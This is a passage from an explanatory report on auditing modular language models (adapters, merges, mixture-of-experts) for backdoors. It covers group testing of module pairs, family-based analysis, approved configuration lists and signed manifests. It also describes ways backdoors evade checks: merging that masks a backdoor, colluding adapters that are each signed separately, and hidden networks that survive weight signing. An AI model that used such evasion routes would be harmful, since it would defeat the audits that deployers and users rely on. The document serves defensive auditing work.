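In principle, an auditor could use a covering array to test 1,000 adapters for the same base model. Fourteen merges would include all 499,500 pairs. But most of these merges would contain about half of the adapters, and a model with 500 adapters merged into it would probably be useless.

Group testing has the same attraction and weakness. It began in the 1940s as a way to screen blood samples, which laboratories mixed so that one negative result could clear a whole group. Similarly, the auditor loads many modules at once and investigates further only if the result is bad.

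Suppose there are eight modules, and the only problem is that modules 3 and 6 are dangerous together. An auditor can find them like this:

1. Load all eight. The test fails, so there is something to find.
2. Load 1 to 4, then 5 to 8. Both groups pass, so the bad pair must have one module in each group.
3. Keep 5 to 8 loaded and add 1 and 2. The test passes, so the first culprit is 3 or 4.
4. Replace 1 and 2 with 3. The test fails, so the first culprit is 3.
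5. Keep 3 and add 5 and 6. The test fails, so the second culprit is 5 or 6.
6. Remove 6. The test passes, so the second culprit is 6.

This takes seven tests, while testing every pair separately would take 28. With 1,024 modules, the same method needs at most 21 tests to find one bad pair among 523,776.

The method assumes that adding a harmless module never hides a fault and that a group without a bad pair always passes. Both assumptions can fail when modules interfere with each other. Suppose a model needs a refusal score of at least 5 to refuse, and adapters P and Q together lower its score from 10 to 4. If the group also contains an adapter that raises the score by 4, the total is 8 and the group passes. Ten adapters that each lower the score by 0.6 also bring it down to 4, so that group fails although every pair in it is safe.

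Chen and colleagues' merged language models show both problems. A test of their six-model average would have missed the backdoor in the attacker's model, because averaging stopped the backdoor from working. Their seven-model merge at full strength would have failed the test, but the auditor could not have told which model caused the failure.

Smaller groups reduce the interference but save less time. A merge of five adapters includes ten pairs, so covering all 499,500 pairs takes at least 49,950 merges. At one minute each, that is 35 days on one GPU, compared with 347 days for testing each pair separately. The auditor would first have to check that merges of five adapters known to be clean normally pass.

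Group testing should work better for parts that do not interfere. SBA Research (2022) describes a method that uses only test results to identify which input values activate a fault planted in a circuit. Under certain assumptions, it is guaranteed to locate every such fault whose trigger has no more than a chosen number of inputs. Digital circuits suit this approach because each test has a clear right answer. A detector that gives false alarms would often misdirect the search.

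### Analysing all configurations together

Family-based analysis avoids choosing configurations by treating the choice of modules as an unknown and checking many configurations in a single calculation. *Generic Analysis of Model Product Lines via Constraint Lifting* (2020) contrasts it with checking each complete product and with checking each feature. With adapters, a hub that screens single uploads is checking features, and a company that tests its final merge is checking a product.

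Suppose the refusal score starts at 10 and the model has 32 optional modules. Two of them, P and Q, each lower the score by 3, and each of the other 30 lowers it by at most 0.05. The auditor wants to know which configurations keep the score at 5 or above.

With all 32 modules on, the score could be as low as 10 − 6 − 1.5 = 2.5, so one calculation is not enough to clear the model. The auditor then splits the problem according to whether P and Q are on:

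| P | Q | Possible scores | Result for all 2^30 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 8.5 to 10 | Safe |
| on | off | 5.5 to 7 | Safe |
| off | on | 5.5 to 7 | Safe |
| on | on | 2.5 to 4 | Unsafe |

Five calculations are enough to classify all 4.3 billion configurations. The auditor also learns the exact cause of the problem and can fix it by preventing P and Q from running together.

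The method has worked on large programs. Halin and colleagues cite researchers who checked the Linux kernel for one class of errors across its configurations, and others who tested variants of the WordPress publishing system by running shared code only once. Halin and colleagues did not use the method on JHipster because its options affect files in several programming languages, and adapting the tools would have taken a lot of work.

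*Variability Abstractions* (2015) explains that the analysis saves work by treating configurations that behave alike as one. In the worst case they all behave differently, and the number of cases still doubles with each added option. The paper proposes ignoring some of the differences, which makes the analysis faster but less precise. An auditor would then have more configurations that the analysis can't show to be either safe or backdoored.

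The auditor also needs to know that the combined analysis is correct. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) splits this into two claims, that the original analysis is correct for a single product and that the combined version faithfully extends it. Neither claim usually depends on the particular family of products, so a developer could establish both once for a verifier and then use that verifier on many modular models.

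Nobody seems to have published a family-based analysis of backdoors in a modular neural network. The closest work reuses proofs between similar networks. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) cites two papers by Ugare and co-authors, one about re-verifying a network after a change and one about transferring proofs between approximate versions of a network. These methods could help a company that ships the same model at several levels of precision. They check one version at a time, so they would reduce the computation needed for each check but not the number of checks.

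Modules in a real network do not add fixed amounts to a single score, so the bounds may be too wide to prove anything. A designer could make verification easier by capping how much each module can change the signals that pass through it.

### An approved list

These methods are all meant to cover a huge number of configurations. A deployer can avoid most of the work by deciding in advance which configurations to allow. If a product needs only 20, checking each for half an hour takes ten hours on one machine.

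The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers tested all worked, so users who kept to those 12 would never have encountered the six faults. But limiting everyone to them would also have ruled out more than 16,000 other working configurations. A company can rule out fewer working configurations by adding new ones when customers ask for them, after testing each one.

The list has to describe exactly what will run. For each configuration, it should specify:

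- the base model and every module, including their versions
- the merge weights and the merging program
- the numerical precision and any pruning
- the compiler, its settings and the type of hardware
- the software that loads the model and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts that run for each token.

The program that loads the model should then refuse any configuration not on the list. A warning would not be enough, because an attacker could persuade users to ignore it. Refusal is practical for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but much harder to enforce when people download the weights, since they can load them with a different program.

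Each token's path through a mixture-of-experts model depends on the input, so an approved list cannot fix it. The list can still prevent someone from changing the router or the routing software after the audit.

After a change, the company has to retest only the configurations that the change affects. For example, if it has 50 approved configurations and updates a module that 12 of them use, it has to retest only those 12. If it updates the base model, it has to retest all 50. The company should keep the old versions available until the new ones have passed, so that nobody is tempted to skip the tests to restore a service.

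### What a signature proves

The loading program can recognise an approved file by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file does. It calculates the hash of each file and compares it with the one on the list. The auditor protects the list with a digital signature.

Standards for this already exist. The US standard for digital signatures is FIPS 186-5, published in 2023, and FIPS 204 added a method designed to resist quantum computers in 2024. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing machine-learning models. The signer lists the hashes of all the files in a model and signs the list, so a user can detect a missing, altered or added file.

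A valid signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, not that the model is safe or that anybody tested it. A supplier who plants a backdoor can still sign the model, and a thief who steals the key can sign in the supplier's name. Signing the weights also does not protect against the hidden networks of Guo and colleagues, because the software rearranges the weights after they pass the check.

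When modules are signed separately, two colluding adapters can both have valid signatures even though nobody has approved the pair. The auditor should therefore sign the complete configuration, including the merge weights and settings. The signed record should also list the tests the configuration passed and the version of the detector or verifier used.

If an auditor finds a backdoor in a configuration it has already approved, the signature remains mathematically valid, and an attacker could offer the old files to users who have not heard about the problem. The loading program therefore needs to check an up-to-date list of withdrawn approvals, or approvals need to expire unless the auditor renews them. Expiry dates also give the auditor a regular occasion to test old configurations with newer detectors.
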